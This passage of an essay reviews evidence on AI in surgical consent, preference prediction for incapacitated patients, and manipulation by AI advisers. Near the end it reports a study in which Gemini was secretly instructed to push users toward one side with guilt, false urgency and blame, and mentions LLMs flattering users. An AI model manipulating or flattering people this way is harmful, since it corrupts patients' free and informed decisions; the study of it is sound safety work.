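A doctor's presence also matters because chatbots make mistakes during real consultations. Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, studied 36 people about to have a hip replaced. A doctor answered questions from the first 12, ChatGPT answered those from the next 12, and a version of ChatGPT that drew on the hospital's information document answered those from the last 12. In the two ChatGPT groups, the doctor typed in each question and read the answer aloud. Ordinary ChatGPT gave false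 or misleading information in 15 of 39 answers (38%), and the version with the hospital's document did so in 5 of 52 (10%). The doctor corrected the errors before the session ended.

Patients rated themselves better informed with the hospital's version than with ordinary ChatGPT. They also asked more questions when a chatbot was answering. The two chatbot groups asked 39 and 52 questions, and the group with only a doctor asked 20. These appear to be group totals, so a typical patient asked a doctor about two questions and a chatbot three or four. The groups were small and the researchers didn't assign patients at random, but it is plausible that people hold back questions when a busy doctor has to answer them.

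### Decision aids that include a prediction

Frank can know the general risks of a knee replacement without knowing how likely it is to help him. Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, tested a tool that tries to estimate this. It uses a machine-learning model trained on earlier patients' records, not an LLM. Patients first read about their options, then rated how much pain relief they wanted, how much surgical risk they would accept and how committed they were to the recovery. The patient and the surgeon then both received a report with the patient's estimated chances of improvement and of complications. The comparison group got only the educational material and usual care.

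Among the 129 patients analysed, those with the full tool scored 68.9 out of 100 for decision quality, compared with 48.8 for the others. The score comes from patients' answers about the conversation, such as whether the clinician had offered them a choice, discussed the pros and cons and asked what they wanted. It measures reasonably well whether patients took part in the decision, but not whether they understood it.

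The same group then ran a larger trial comparing 101 patients who had the full tool with 100 who had only the education (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025, *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*).

| Measure | Full tool | Education only |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Decisional conflict | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Received the treatment they preferred | 91% | 76% |
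| Decision regret at 3 months | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| Decision regret at 6 to 9 months | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| Knee health at 3 months | 51.4 | 48.3 |
| Knee health at 6 to 9 months | 69.5 | 47.0 |

The differences at three months could easily be due to chance, but the others probably aren't. The improvement in knee health is surprisingly large for a tool used before a single consultation. Surgery doesn't obviously explain it, since 25% of patients with the full tool had a knee replaced, compared with 15% of the others, and that difference could also be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the tool made patients more engaged and more likely to follow their treatment plan. That is possible, but patients rated their own knees and knew which group they were in, so another team should replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

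The lower regret may reflect how the knees turned out more than how well patients had decided. At three months, the two groups had similar knee health and reported similar regret. Regret clearly differed only once knee health did too.

Neither trial shows how much the AI contributed. Patients given the full tool received a personal prediction and also answered questions about their preferences, and the questions alone might have produced much of the benefit. The question about recovery could help Frank more than the prediction, because if he had to rate how ready he was to take time off to recover, he might finally mention that his wife depends on him.

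The 2025 trial also did not include the knowledge test that comes with the decision-quality questionnaire. The researchers explain that the test focused too much on surgery and would have added 19 questions to an already long list. Those reasons are understandable, but they mean that the larger trial also can't show whether patients with the tool knew more.

### How much of the evidence is about understanding

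Dababneh and colleagues reviewed 33 studies, found in a February 2025 search, and concluded that AI could improve consent. Most of the studies can support this only indirectly. Eighteen evaluated answers to patients' questions and ten evaluated documents, usually with expert ratings or readability formulas. Only five examined AI in the consent process itself.

The review's text mentions three randomized trials, but its table lists four, by Aydin, Chung, Gan and Jayakumar. Four is the better count because all four papers report random assignment. According to the review, the trials showed that patients who used AI understood more than those who went through traditional consent. Aydin's trial supports this with a test, and Chung's with clinicians' impressions of nine men in each group. Gan's trial instead measured anxiety and satisfaction, and Jayakumar's collected patients' accounts of how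 the decision was made.

The later trials don't change this much, because PEAR relied on self-ratings and the urogynaecology trial found no difference. A fairly inexpensive trial could settle the matter by asking patients to describe the main risks and alternatives in their own words, a day or two after the consent conversation and without the form in front of them. It should also include a group that gets a good video or a teach-back conversation, since those already work.

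### May a machine take consent?

In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) point out that surgeons routinely delegate much of the consent process to other members of the team, such as junior doctors, who often lack the time and knowledge to do it well. They consider whether a conversational AI could do the job instead. Taking this delegation into account makes the comparison fairer to AI, because the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a tired junior doctor who has never performed the operation.

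The public seems willing to accept consent involving AI but is less satisfied with the process. Koliou and colleagues asked 376 people in the UK to read about a patient's consent conversation, and varied who was said to have conducted it. When an AI was involved, 87.6% judged the consent valid, but only 59.5% were satisfied with the process. When the same conversation was attributed to a junior doctor or a surgeon, more than 93% were satisfied. The information was identical, so the drop in satisfaction must come from the idea of a machine providing it. Most patients in the hip replacement study also said they would prefer a human clinician who gave less accurate information to a more accurate AI on its own.

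These answers show what people would like, which is a good reason to offer them a choice. They don't settle whether the consent is valid. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, consent could be valid even if the patient had talked only to a chatbot. But someone still has to find out whether the patient understands the operation and is freely authorising it.

Koliou and colleagues would let AI explain approved information, draft translations, collect a patient's questions and ask the patient to explain the operation back. Clinicians would assess the patient's capacity to decide, judge whether the choice is voluntary and confirm the final authorisation. They would also check that a risk estimate applies to the particular patient, and decide who has authority to consent for a child or for someone who lacks capacity. An LLM may put an estimate from a tested prediction model into plain words, but it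 should not produce its own estimate.

This division is sensible, though the reasons for some parts are stronger than for others. Researchers have at least begun to test AI on explaining and translating. A chatbot could also gather useful evidence about a patient's capacity to consent, because a patient who can't follow a simple conversation from one minute to the next will probably show it. But none of the trials here tested whether a chatbot would notice, and it would be a serious mistake either to miss a patient who lacks capacity or to judge a capable patient incapable.

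Whether a patient consents voluntarily is even harder to judge from a conversation on a screen. A man whose family has threatened him into donating a kidney might answer every question about the operation correctly. A surgeon could miss the threat too, but she can notice if his brother answers for him and ask the brother to wait outside.

If a chatbot explains a procedure, the clinician also loses the chance to see how the patient reacts. A surgeon who describes a knee replacement herself can notice when the patient looks puzzled or goes quiet at the mention of six weeks on crutches. If he heard the explanation from a chatbot the night before, she will have to ask him what he thinks he is agreeing to and how he will manage at home, which would use some of the time the chatbot saved.

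## Can an AI prediction speak for a patient who cannot consent?

An unconscious patient can't give informed consent. If she left no instructions that cover her situation, doctors usually ask a relative for a substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgement into the factual question of what the patient would have chosen if she had been able to decide, and the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. AI might help with the factual question, since answering it means making a prediction.

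### How well relatives guess

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in an imagined situation, and a relative or other stand-in separately guessed their answers. In one study, patients imagined they had been in a coma for months after a stroke, with little chance of waking, and said whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and stand-ins and 19,526 pairs of answers, the guesses were right about 68% of the time. Stand-ins chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

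Talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy in that review, but some of the studies in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found that relatives guessed better if they had heard the patient discuss such wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people can't entirely put their own wishes aside, even though they believe they should follow their partner's.

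A figure such as 68% is hard to interpret without knowing how much patients' answers varied. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, relatives guessed whether 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% were right. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who guessed "yes" every time would have done slightly better. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

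kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Patients and relatives each said "yes" 97.5% of the time, so they would agree by chance about 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Their observed agreement was 96%, which gives a kappa of (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Predicting from similar people

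Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could replace relatives' guesses. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives 78.4%. The rule did this well even though it contained nothing about the individual patient, but these scenarios were probably easier than average.

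Rid and Wendler developed this idea into the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they proposed surveying large numbers of people about their backgrounds, attitudes and experiences, and the treatment they would want in imagined situations. A statistical model would use the answers of similar people to estimate what a particular patient would want. Shalowitz and colleagues give the example of a well-educated Native American man of 70 who has severe Alzheimer's disease and develops pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics, his doctors have strong evidence that he would too.

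But if he belongs to the other 10%, the prediction will be wrong, and nothing in his background may reveal it. A Swiss survey shows how high average accuracy can hide this problem. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 667 people aged 50 or over who had partners. If they lost capacity and doctors thought they were unlikely to regain it, 94.6% would want to forgo all life-prolonging measures. Only 81.3% correctly knew their partner's wishes on this. Assuming that everyone would refuse would therefore be more accurate than asking a partner, but it would be wrong about every patient who wanted to go on living.

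### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a predictor based on the individual. They would fine-tune an LLM, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text, using material by or about the patient. That material could include:

- emails, blog posts and social media posts
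- health records, past treatment decisions and, with permission, transcripts of conversations with doctors
- answers to questions about treatment, or choices in games that make people trade one thing against another
- relatives' answers about the patient, probably collected after the patient loses capacity.

The system would predict which treatment the patient would want and how much they would want their family involved. It would also estimate how certain the patient was and how strongly they felt, to distinguish a firm refusal from a slight preference.

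Researchers can test such a predictor by asking people with capacity what they would want in imagined situations, then comparing their answers with the predictor's and a relative's guesses. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, also suggest asking the same of people who are about to lose capacity, and asking them again if they recover, though the illness may have changed what they want. As of April 2026, the team had not finished and tested a detailed prototype.

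The choice of what to predict also matters. Earp and colleagues agree with a critic, Schwan, that the predictor should find the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, even if fear would have led the patient to choose something else. They would give an unconscious man a drip even if he had always refused one out of a terror of needles. But the usual test compares predictions with what people say they would choose, so predicting the drip would count as a mistake.

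### What the first tests found

The closest thing to a working predictor uses ordinary machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict who would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used data likely to be in health records, and a third included more about personal preferences. All three models predicted people's answers more accurately than those people's partners did, and the best model was right 70.6% of the time.

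According to Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast by a physician and an AI researcher, people guessed their partner's CPR preference correctly about 58% of the time. Meier and colleagues' figures help explain that low number. In their sample, 63.3% of people wanted CPR, 27.3% guessed their partner's preference incorrectly, and others said they did not know it.

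| Way of guessing | Right | Wrong | "No idea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the partner | about 58% | about 27% | about 15% |
| Saying "yes" for everyone | about 63% | about 37% | 0% |
| Best model | 71% | 29% | 0% |

The table combines slightly different groups from the Swiss survey, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that partners who gave an answer were right about 68% of the time, not much less often than the best model. That model was only about seven percentage points more accurate than the "yes for everyone" rule. Much of its advantage over partners seems to come from always giving an answer. That helps if doctors have no other evidence, but a partner who admits not knowing alerts them that the patient's wishes are unclear.

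The evidence on LLMs is less direct. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 70.5% of the other 20 correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. With only five examples, its accuracy was 53%. The researchers didn't ask any relatives to make the same predictions.

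*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether LLMs could predict a person's views on which patient should receive a kidney. Showing the LLMs 20 of the person's own decisions hardly improved their predictions, but a small model trained on the same 20 decisions correctly predicted 82% of the person's other choices. For some decisions, a short set of well-designed questions and a simple model may therefore work better than an LLM trained on years of emails.

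Earp and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because of a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and had LLMs answer a survey as each person would. The LLMs reproduced people's answers about 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives achieve. But if people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, the LLMs would have matched only 68%, the usual figure for relatives.

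### Should anyone use such a prediction?

Using AI to predict a patient's wishes is easiest to justify when the patient has no relatives, because doctors would otherwise know almost nothing about what the patient wanted. A prediction might also help families feel less alone with a life-or-death decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea. The other five said they had decided according to the patient's best interests, so a prediction of the patient's wishes wouldn't have helped them. Participants wanted to control how a predictor was used, and some worried that it could be used to deny expensive care. They were judging an imagined tool, and a real prediction that contradicted what they believed could have made the decision harder.

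Annoni objects that even an accurate prediction doesn't respect a patient's autonomy. As Marchegiani (2026) explains in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Annoni thinks the patient must have expressed the preference through an act of self-determination, such as an advance directive. A pattern in a patient's emails doesn't seem to be a decision by the patient, and a daughter's guess about her mother's wishes isn't one either, but the daughter has the authority to decide and can be asked to justify her choice. There would be a stronger case for using a predictor if the patient had asked for it while she still had capacity. Ballantyne and Style suggest going further and having the predictor draft an advance directive that the patient can correct. Once she has approved the draft, doctors can follow her own instructions.

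A prediction may also rest on reasons the patient would reject. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A system trained on those orders could treat a patient's fear of neglect as a wish for every possible treatment. Earp and colleagues reply that a personalised predictor would rely less on group patterns. They add that if a son correctly remembers that his father wanted a treatment, nobody expects him to explain why. This is a good defence of a prediction based on something the father said, but a weaker defence of one based on his shopping history.

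Marchegiani sees a problem with the personalised predictor whether or not the patient's records show what she wanted. If they do, her family should read the records themselves. If they don't, the LLM will rely on what it has learned about other people and present the result as her preference. Marchegiani would instead have AI search the records and show the family relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources.

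Her example is Alice, who has severe brain damage after a car crash. For most of her life, Alice wrote that withdrawing life support was a sin, as her church taught. More recently, she told a close friend that she had doubts, while repeating the old view to her family. An LLM trained on all her messages would probably reproduce the view she had expressed most often. A search of her messages would show both views, but it would also reveal to her family the doubts she had hidden.

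A search is better than a prediction when a few statements matter most. But the dilemma leaves out evidence that is informative only in combination. None of the 20 kidney decisions showed on its own what the person would choose next, yet together they made fairly accurate predictions possible. A family could look through the same 20 decisions and miss the pattern.

Patients' wishes can change too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most people's end-of-life preferences stayed stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. This is also a problem for relatives and advance directives. A predictor might handle it better than they do if it gave more weight to recent statements, but worse if it gave old emails the same weight as recent ones.

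Finally, relatives may defer to the prediction, as people often do with AI advice, or feel that they have to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues would make its use optional, show how uncertain it is and treat it as one piece of evidence among several. They also think that disagreeing with the prediction could help a relative notice that her own needs are influencing her. These ideas are sensible, but whether a grieving family can treat the hospital's prediction as only one piece of evidence still needs to be tested.

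### When the predictor and the daughter disagree

Suppose Margaret, who is 78, has had a stroke and now has pneumonia. She can't communicate, and she will probably die without a ventilator. If she survives, she will need daily care but should be able to recognise her family. A predictor gives a 70% chance that she would refuse the ventilator. Her daughter Ruth says her mother would want it.

Margaret's doctors can combine the two opinions if they assume that the predictor's percentages are reliable and that Ruth is as accurate as the average relative, at 68%. If Margaret would refuse, Ruth had a 32% chance of wrongly saying she would accept. If Margaret would accept, Ruth had a 68% chance of saying so. Refusing therefore has a weight of 0.70 × 0.32 = 0.224, and accepting has a weight of 0.30 × 0.68 = 0.204. The chance that Margaret would refuse is 0.224 / 0.428, or about 52%, so her doctors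 are almost where they would be with no evidence. The calculation also assumes that Ruth and the predictor make unrelated mistakes. If the predictor had already used Ruth's answers, the calculation would count her opinion twice.

The doctors should therefore ask Ruth for her reasons. Ruth says Margaret told her last winter, after a friend's stroke, that she would put up with anything if she could still sit with her grandchildren. Suppose a woman who would accept the ventilator is four times as likely to say this as one who would refuse. If the doctors use this remark in place of Ruth's average accuracy, the weights become 0.70 for refusing and 0.30 × 4 = 1.20 for accepting, and the chance of refusal falls to about 37%.

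The doctors also check what the predictor relied on and find emails from ten years ago, when Margaret's husband was dying on a ventilator and she begged her sister never to let that happen to her. He had no chance of recovery, so the emails are weaker evidence of what she would want now than the 70% suggested. If the doctors wrongly withhold the ventilator, Margaret dies, but if they wrongly start it, they can still stop, so Ruth and the doctors might agree to try it for a week and then decide again. If Ruth had offered no reason except that her mother was "a fighter", the emails would have deserved more weight.

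## When does an AI's influence make a choice less than voluntary?

A patient can have full capacity, understand every fact about an operation and still not choose it freely. Suppose Frank is deciding whether to have his knee replaced. His surgeon might persuade him with reasons, such as figures on how patients like him have fared, which leaves his choice free. His son might coerce him by threatening to stop helping with Frank's wife unless he signs. Or the surgeon might manipulate him by repeatedly saying, with no reason to believe it, that his knee is a burden to his wife, until he feels too guilty to refuse.

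*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) points out that rational persuasion works only if the evidence holds up under the person's scrutiny. An AI adviser that can only talk has little power to coerce anyone, so the main worry is manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

### Frightening facts that are all true

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts an AI that gives someone facts to help them make a good healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a bad one. This distinction is harder to apply when the facts an AI gives cause fear.

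Suppose Frank is considering a knee replacement, which gives good relief to 60 in 100 patients like him and a deep infection to one in 100. He asks a chatbot about the operation. It gives him nine paragraphs on infection, including the repeat operations and a man who lost his leg, and one sentence on relief. Everything it tells him is true, and he decides against surgery. Has the chatbot manipulated him?

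*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) groups most accounts of manipulation by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Requiring manipulation to bypass reason completely is too strict, because little except perhaps subliminal advertising would qualify. Frank's case wouldn't, since he read the reply and thought about it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum more plausibly define manipulation as hidden influence that the person couldn't easily become aware of. Frank can see the frightening facts but not how one-sided the selection is, so on this account the chatbot has manipulated him if he takes the reply for a balanced summary. It hasn't if it opened by saying that it would list the worst outcomes. That distinction seems sensible, but the account leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Counting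 every non-rational influence as manipulation would include them, but it would also include graphic warnings about smoking, which don't seem manipulative even when smokers learn nothing new from them.

The trickery account fits Frank's case better. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, if someone dwells on what matters less to the choice. So the chatbot can mislead Frank without saying anything false, by fixing his attention on a small risk and leaving him more afraid than the risk warrants.

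Whether the reply distorts Frank's judgement depends on how he saw the risk before reading it. If he had been ignoring the risk because his neighbour's operation went well, the nine paragraphs might make his fear more proportionate to it.

Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out peer pressure, which needn't involve any false belief or misplaced feeling. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward, and they call this manipulation by pressure. Frank's chatbot puts no such pressure on him, because he can close the window without consequence. That might change if he had come to treat it as a friend whose approval he wanted.

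Most philosophers who write about pressure say only that some manipulation works through it, so their accounts can be combined with other accounts of manipulation. Noggle's more recent theory tries to unite these accounts by treating manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty belief or feeling, or giving in against one's better judgement.

When an AI adviser stresses frightening facts, the most useful question is whether the person ends up more afraid than the risk warrants. The person's estimate of the risk is easy to check. If Frank now thinks that 30 in 100 patients get an infection, when the true figure is one in 100, the reply has misled him, even if every sentence in it was accurate. If he knows the true figure and is still terrified, it is harder to judge whether his fear is excessive, because people can reasonably care a great deal about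 a small chance of disaster.

### Does someone have to intend it?

Many accounts of manipulation assume a manipulator who intends to influence someone in a faulty way, and it is unclear whether a chatbot has intentions. Sometimes a person behind the chatbot has that intention. For example, an insurer that would save money if Frank refused surgery could instruct its chatbot to dwell on the risk of infection. Michael Klenk's account may fit better when nobody planned the slant. He thinks manipulators influence others without regard to whether their method shows people good reasons, so carelessness is enough. A company might therefore count as a manipulator if it trained a chatbot to win users' approval and never checked whether the answers helped them reason.

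The intention probably matters more for blame than for consent. Suppose a printing error had left the page on benefits out of a hospital leaflet. Nobody would have manipulated Frank, but his view of the operation would be just as one-sided. Philosophers might say that he lacked understanding rather than freedom. Either way, his surgeon would have good reason to go through the decision with him again.

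Manipulation can also support a choice someone has already made freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner, is tempted to go back, and stays away because a friend manipulates her. Honest help would have been better, but the friend has arguably protected her autonomy. An AI adviser could do something similar at the person's request. If a man who has given up drinking asks a chatbot to frighten him whenever he wavers, the fear hardly makes his sobriety less voluntary.

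### When the influence comes from a third party

The surgeon who asks for Frank's consent may know nothing about his chatbot. Coercion seems to make consent less than voluntary whether or not the surgeon knows about it, as with the man whose family threatened him into giving up a kidney.

The source seems to matter more with misleading information. Suppose a friend falsely tells Frank that her new knee was painless from the first day, and he signs partly because of it. Few people would say that his consent is void, but many would if the surgeon had told him the same lie to get his signature.

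One explanation is that consent both expresses the patient's decision and gives the surgeon permission to do something that would otherwise be an assault. The lie damages Frank's decision equally in both cases. But a surgeon who lies can't fairly rely on the permission she got by lying, whereas one who explained the operation properly and checked that Frank understood can rely on his permission in good faith. On this view, a third party's influence has to damage the decision more than the surgeon's own would before it invalidates consent. Threats usually do enough damage, and a chatbot might too if it spent weeks agreeing with a frightened man that his doctors were lying to him.

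The surgeon's good faith also has limits. If Frank says he read that a third of patients get an infection, she has to correct him, wherever he read it.

Who provides the chatbot also matters. When a hospital gives patients a chatbot to explain an operation, the chatbot does part of the surgeon's job, so the hospital should answer for its exaggerations as it would for hers. A general chatbot that Frank uses at home is more like the friend. A chatbot run by a company that sells knee implants is more troubling than either, because the company profits if he agrees to the operation and the surgeon may never know he used it.

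### The case for leaning on AI

In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) reject the idea that a free choice must be made without outside influence. They compare medical consent with buying a house. Before committing their savings, buyers look at websites, ask relatives who own homes and pay for legal advice, rather than relying on a short talk with the estate agent. Yet the formal consent process typically treats patients as deciding alone after one conversation with a doctor.

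Allen and colleagues argue that people never really decide that way. Everyone depends on other people and on tools to understand complicated choices and apply their values to them. They call this support "scaffolding" and make the stronger claim that it is part of autonomy, not just a useful addition to it. If so, the fact that an AI influenced Frank does not by itself make his choice less voluntary.

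They think a well-built LLM could make a patient's choice more fully their own. Besides answering questions, it could help patients work out what their vague values mean for the decision. For example, Frank may say that he values his independence, and the LLM could ask whether he would accept months of needing help in return for years of walking without pain. It could also help patients discuss the decision with relatives and tell support from pressure. Some patients might refuse treatment more often with an LLM, because it is easier to say no when no doctor is watching.

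Allen and colleagues accept that an LLM will steer people to some extent, but argue that doctors do too. Somebody has to choose the order and wording of the facts, and even small gifts from drug companies affect what doctors prescribe. They add that hospitals can audit an LLM more easily than a surgeon. This is true of the LLM's answers, since auditors can put the same question to it thousands of times. They also suggest that people can trace why it gave a particular answer, which is less clear.

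One reply to the worry that patients and doctors will lose skills is that Socrates feared writing would ruin people's memories. Writing may have weakened memory somewhat, but it let people think about far more than they could remember.

Much of this is persuasive. Frank is no less free for having asked a lawyer about a house or a chatbot about his knee. But even if some influence is unavoidable, that doesn't excuse every influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a packed subway train who is bound to bump into other passengers, but who deliberately bumps a rival off the train to make him late for a job interview. The crowding doesn't excuse him, and similarly, a surgeon who has to mention either survival or death first isn't entitled to pick whichever wording will get the patient to sign.

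Allen and colleagues don't use the argument as an excuse, because they ask a lot of the system and of the hospitals that run it:

- The patient first discusses goals and values with a doctor, then uses the LLM for as long as they like. The doctor reads a report of their questions and misunderstandings, talks these through and confirms consent.
- Hospitals offer the LLM routinely, but patients can decline it.
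- The LLM presents several ways of weighing competing values, asks patients to explain their reasoning and makes clear that it is a support and not an authority.
- Patients control what their relatives can see.
- Hospitals disclose commercial ties, and independent auditors check the framing, the order of the options and the follow-up questions for bias.

Telling people that the LLM is only a support may have little effect. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that social robots trigger instincts that people may be unable to resist even when they know how the robot works. They think robots affect people more strongly than characters on a screen do, so their argument applies less to chatbots. But the bank's chatbot that promoted index funds was just as influential when people knew who had provided it.

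Testing whether such a system strengthens autonomy is also hard. Allen and colleagues recognise that comparing the choices of patients with and without the LLM isn't enough, because good support should change some choices. They would instead measure whether the choice fits the values the patient stated earlier, whether the patient would still make it after reconsidering, and what the patient remembers. They would also ask whether the patient feels in charge of the decision and can explain it in terms of their own values.

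A manipulated patient could do well on several of these tests. After reading the nine paragraphs on infection, Frank might stick to his refusal, feel that it was his own, and fluently explain that he wants to stay on his feet for his wife. Testing whether he knew the real chances of infection and relief would reveal more.

Comparing a patient's choice with their earlier values helps only if those values were settled. Allen and colleagues note that people sometimes form their values by choosing, and that an LLM could settle those values for them too soon through the order and wording of its questions. None of the proposed measures would clearly detect this. This is the most serious difficulty for the proposal, though a doctor's questions could have the same effect.

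### An AI with a hidden goal

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how far an LLM could influence people when it was promoting one side. Their nine studies used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two invented health supplements. One sleep supplement, for example, worked quickly but left many users groggy.

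Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group chatted for at least five rounds with Gemini, which had secret instructions to promote one side using manipulative tactics. For the second group, Gemini had the same kind of secret goal, but the researchers didn't tell it to manipulate people and told it not to deceive them or invent facts. The third group read cards that favoured one side.

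To measure changes in belief, the researchers counted how many people who began on the other side of the scale crossed the midpoint, and how many of the rest moved at least half the remaining distance to the end, such as from 60 to 80. To measure behaviour, they recorded whether people signed a petition or asked to see an adviser, and whether they put some of their bonus payment into a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement.

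| Choice | Result | Cards | Gemini with a goal only | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Strengthened their view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance | Invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Public policy | Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy | Strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy | Donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
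| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Strengthened their view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance. In public policy, it also changed more minds than the cards and got more people to sign a petition (about 40%, compared with 34%). The small increase in donations could be due to chance.

In health, Gemini had no clear effect on behaviour. When told to manipulate, it changed more minds than the cards did, but without that instruction it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, and the researchers suspect its safety training made it follow its instructions closely.

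This doesn't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health. When told to manipulate, Gemini changed more minds about health than about public policy (55% versus 49%). Its effect on health looks weak partly because it was compared with the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group and were much more persuasive than the other cards. Choosing an invented supplement is also very different from deciding on an operation, and King warns that behaviour in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

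Not all of these changes of mind resulted from manipulation, since the measures also count people who were convinced by a good argument. Some in finance may have understood the funds better after discussing them. But on the hidden-influence account, even the politer version of Gemini may have manipulated people, because its goal was secret.

The researchers also used an LLM to look for eight manipulative tactics in the public policy chats, such as guilt, false urgency and blaming an outside group. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they didn't. Yet the version that used these tactics more often changed people's minds about as often as the other, and the remaining differences could be due to chance.

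People were less likely to change their beliefs in chats that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in chats that blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No tactic was clearly linked to changes in behaviour. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting its arguments. The counts of these tactics are also uncertain. The LLM that counted them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on difficult ones it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time.

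A hospital therefore couldn't show that a consent chatbot was safe just by counting manipulative phrases. It would also have to check whether the chatbot promoted one option and how patients' choices changed. The study's definition of an appeal to fear covers exaggerated or invented dangers, so a count based on it might well miss the chatbot that frightened Frank with true statements.

### Comparing AI with a good discussion

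Akbulut and colleagues looked for bad influence, whereas *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares AI's influence with a good kind, that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. This standard is attractive because people who disagree about tax, for example, can still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind about it.

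The researchers took 65 proposals from four earlier US polls, on subjects such as tax, energy, voting and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six LLMs, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic and the rest discussed travel.

On average, opinions shifted in the same direction as in the polls. This happened on the questions about US politics (p = 0.02) and AI (p = 0.01), but not among people who had talked about travel. The six LLMs had similar effects, although participants liked some much better than others.

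The spread of opinion shrank by 0.13 points on a ten-point scale in the polls but grew by about 0.1 after the LLM chats. That growth wasn't clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it's safer to conclude only that the chats didn't bring opinions closer together as the polls had. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans also shrank in the polls but barely changed after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that LLMs may tell people what they want to hear more than a political opponent would. They didn't test this, but it fits the evidence on flattering advice.

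A match with the polls is reassuring about a chatbot's average influence, but it doesn't show that anyone reasoned well. If the chatbot frightened some people into one view and flattered others into the opposite one, the average could still match the polls. The researchers say that an LLM might change minds differently than a discussion does. It might also do better than a poll, in which case a difference between them wouldn't be a fault.

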